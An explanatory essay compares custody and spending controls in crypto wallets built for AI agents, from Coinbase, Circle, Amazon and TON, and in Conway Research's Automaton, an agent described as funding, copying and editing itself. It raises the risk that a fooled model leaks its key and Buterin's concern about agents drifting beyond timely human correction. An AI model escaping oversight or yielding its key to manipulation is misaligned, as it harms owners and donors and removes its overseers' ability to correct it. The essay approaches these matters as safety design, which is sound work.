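Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, launched wallets for agents in February 2026. Its *Introducing Agentic Wallets* says that customers can cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction, and that Coinbase automatically blocks high-risk payments. The private key stays in Coinbase's systems, where the model can't see it. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, which describes a related Coinbase product for developers, says that enclaves hide unencrypted keys even from Coinbase.

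Someone who can't read an agent's key may still be able to use it. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* says an agent can sign in with a one-time code sent by email, so anyone who can read that inbox can presumably sign in and spend too. Coinbase's *Server Wallets*, which describes another service for developers, says Coinbase offers to recover keys when customers lose their credentials and lets customers export them. That solves the problem of Dana's lost key, but a customer who has exported a key can no longer say that no human has it.

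Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, splits each key into two shares, both of which are needed to sign. Circle's *Agent Wallets* says that the agent never sees either share and that Circle can't move funds without the customer's authorization. Customers can set daily or monthly limits and list addresses to allow or block. Circle can presumably block a payment by withholding its share. Marino and Juels also mention USDC as one of the stablecoins that can be frozen.

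Amazon also offers payments for agents. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a republished Amazon post, explains that spending limits have to be outside the model because the model might mistake a response for permission to spend, or might pay twice after an unexpected retry.

Other projects let the agent generate its own key. On TON, a blockchain linked to the messaging app Telegram, the agent stores this key in a local file, while a smart contract records a person as the wallet's owner. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* warns that nobody has audited these contracts and recommends using them only for experiments with test money.

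Conway Research makes the strongest claims, advertising *Automaton* as an AI that can earn the money it needs to run and copy itself without a human. When someone first starts the program, it generates an Ethereum wallet and asks for a name, a first instruction and its creator's address. It then buys computing power from Conway Cloud, switches to a cheaper model when money runs low, and stops when its balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code, except for a few protected files that include three laws, the first of which is never to harm people.

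| Wallet | Who can read the agent's key | Limits on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's agentic wallet | Nobody, according to Coinbase | Caps per session and per transaction |
| Circle's agent wallet | Nobody has the whole key, according to Circle | Daily or monthly limits and address lists |
| TON's agentic wallet | Whoever administers the agent's machine | Unclear |
| Automaton | Probably whoever administers the agent's machine, and the agent itself | None in the project's description |

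The entry for Automaton is an inference. The project's description mentions no enclave, and the key is generated by ordinary software on a machine that somebody administers. The agent can also run commands and read files on that machine, so an attacker who fooled the model might get it to reveal the key, which would be worse than a single bad payment.

People are still involved in other ways. The creator has the right to audit every change the agent makes to itself, and can top up its balance with a command. The project's founder, known as Sigil, reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud. The available models include Claude and GPT, whose makers could cut off access.

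Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a similar point in reply to Sigil's announcement. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he objected to such systems' reliance on centralized models. His main worry was what he called the feedback distance between humans and AIs. The longer an agent acts before a person can see the results and correct it, the further it may drift towards goals nobody wanted. A daily limit or a delay on large payments shortens that distance for the agent's spending, but not for its posts.

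### Whose money it is

Coinbase's and Circle's wallets are for people who let an agent spend their money. These people gain nothing by locking themselves out, so they should keep all six powers and limit what the agent can do. They may not need cryptocurrency either. Allen and colleagues point out that software already uses conventional payment systems, where mistakes are often reversible.

An agent that takes money from the public needs a different arrangement, because donors also need protection from its operator. None of the company wallets would stop an owner from secretly spending donations. No single person should be able to sign large payments or change the agent's code, prompt or spending rules. Several people who don't work for the operator should each be able to pause payments. The operator can keep paying for the server and the model, since cutting them off stops the agent without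 giving the operator any money. If followers send money because of what the agent posts, the password to its posting account needs as much protection as its wallet key.

Permanently sealing a key is reasonable when the sum is small and everyone who contributes knows they may never get their money back. An artist who puts $100 beyond anyone's reach to see what an agent does with it risks only that $100. But strangers can send money to any public address, as Truth Terminal's admirers did, and the artist can't refuse it. The program should therefore have a rule from the first day that sends anything above a set balance to a wallet with a recovery procedure, because nobody can add the rule later if the sealed code accepts no updates.
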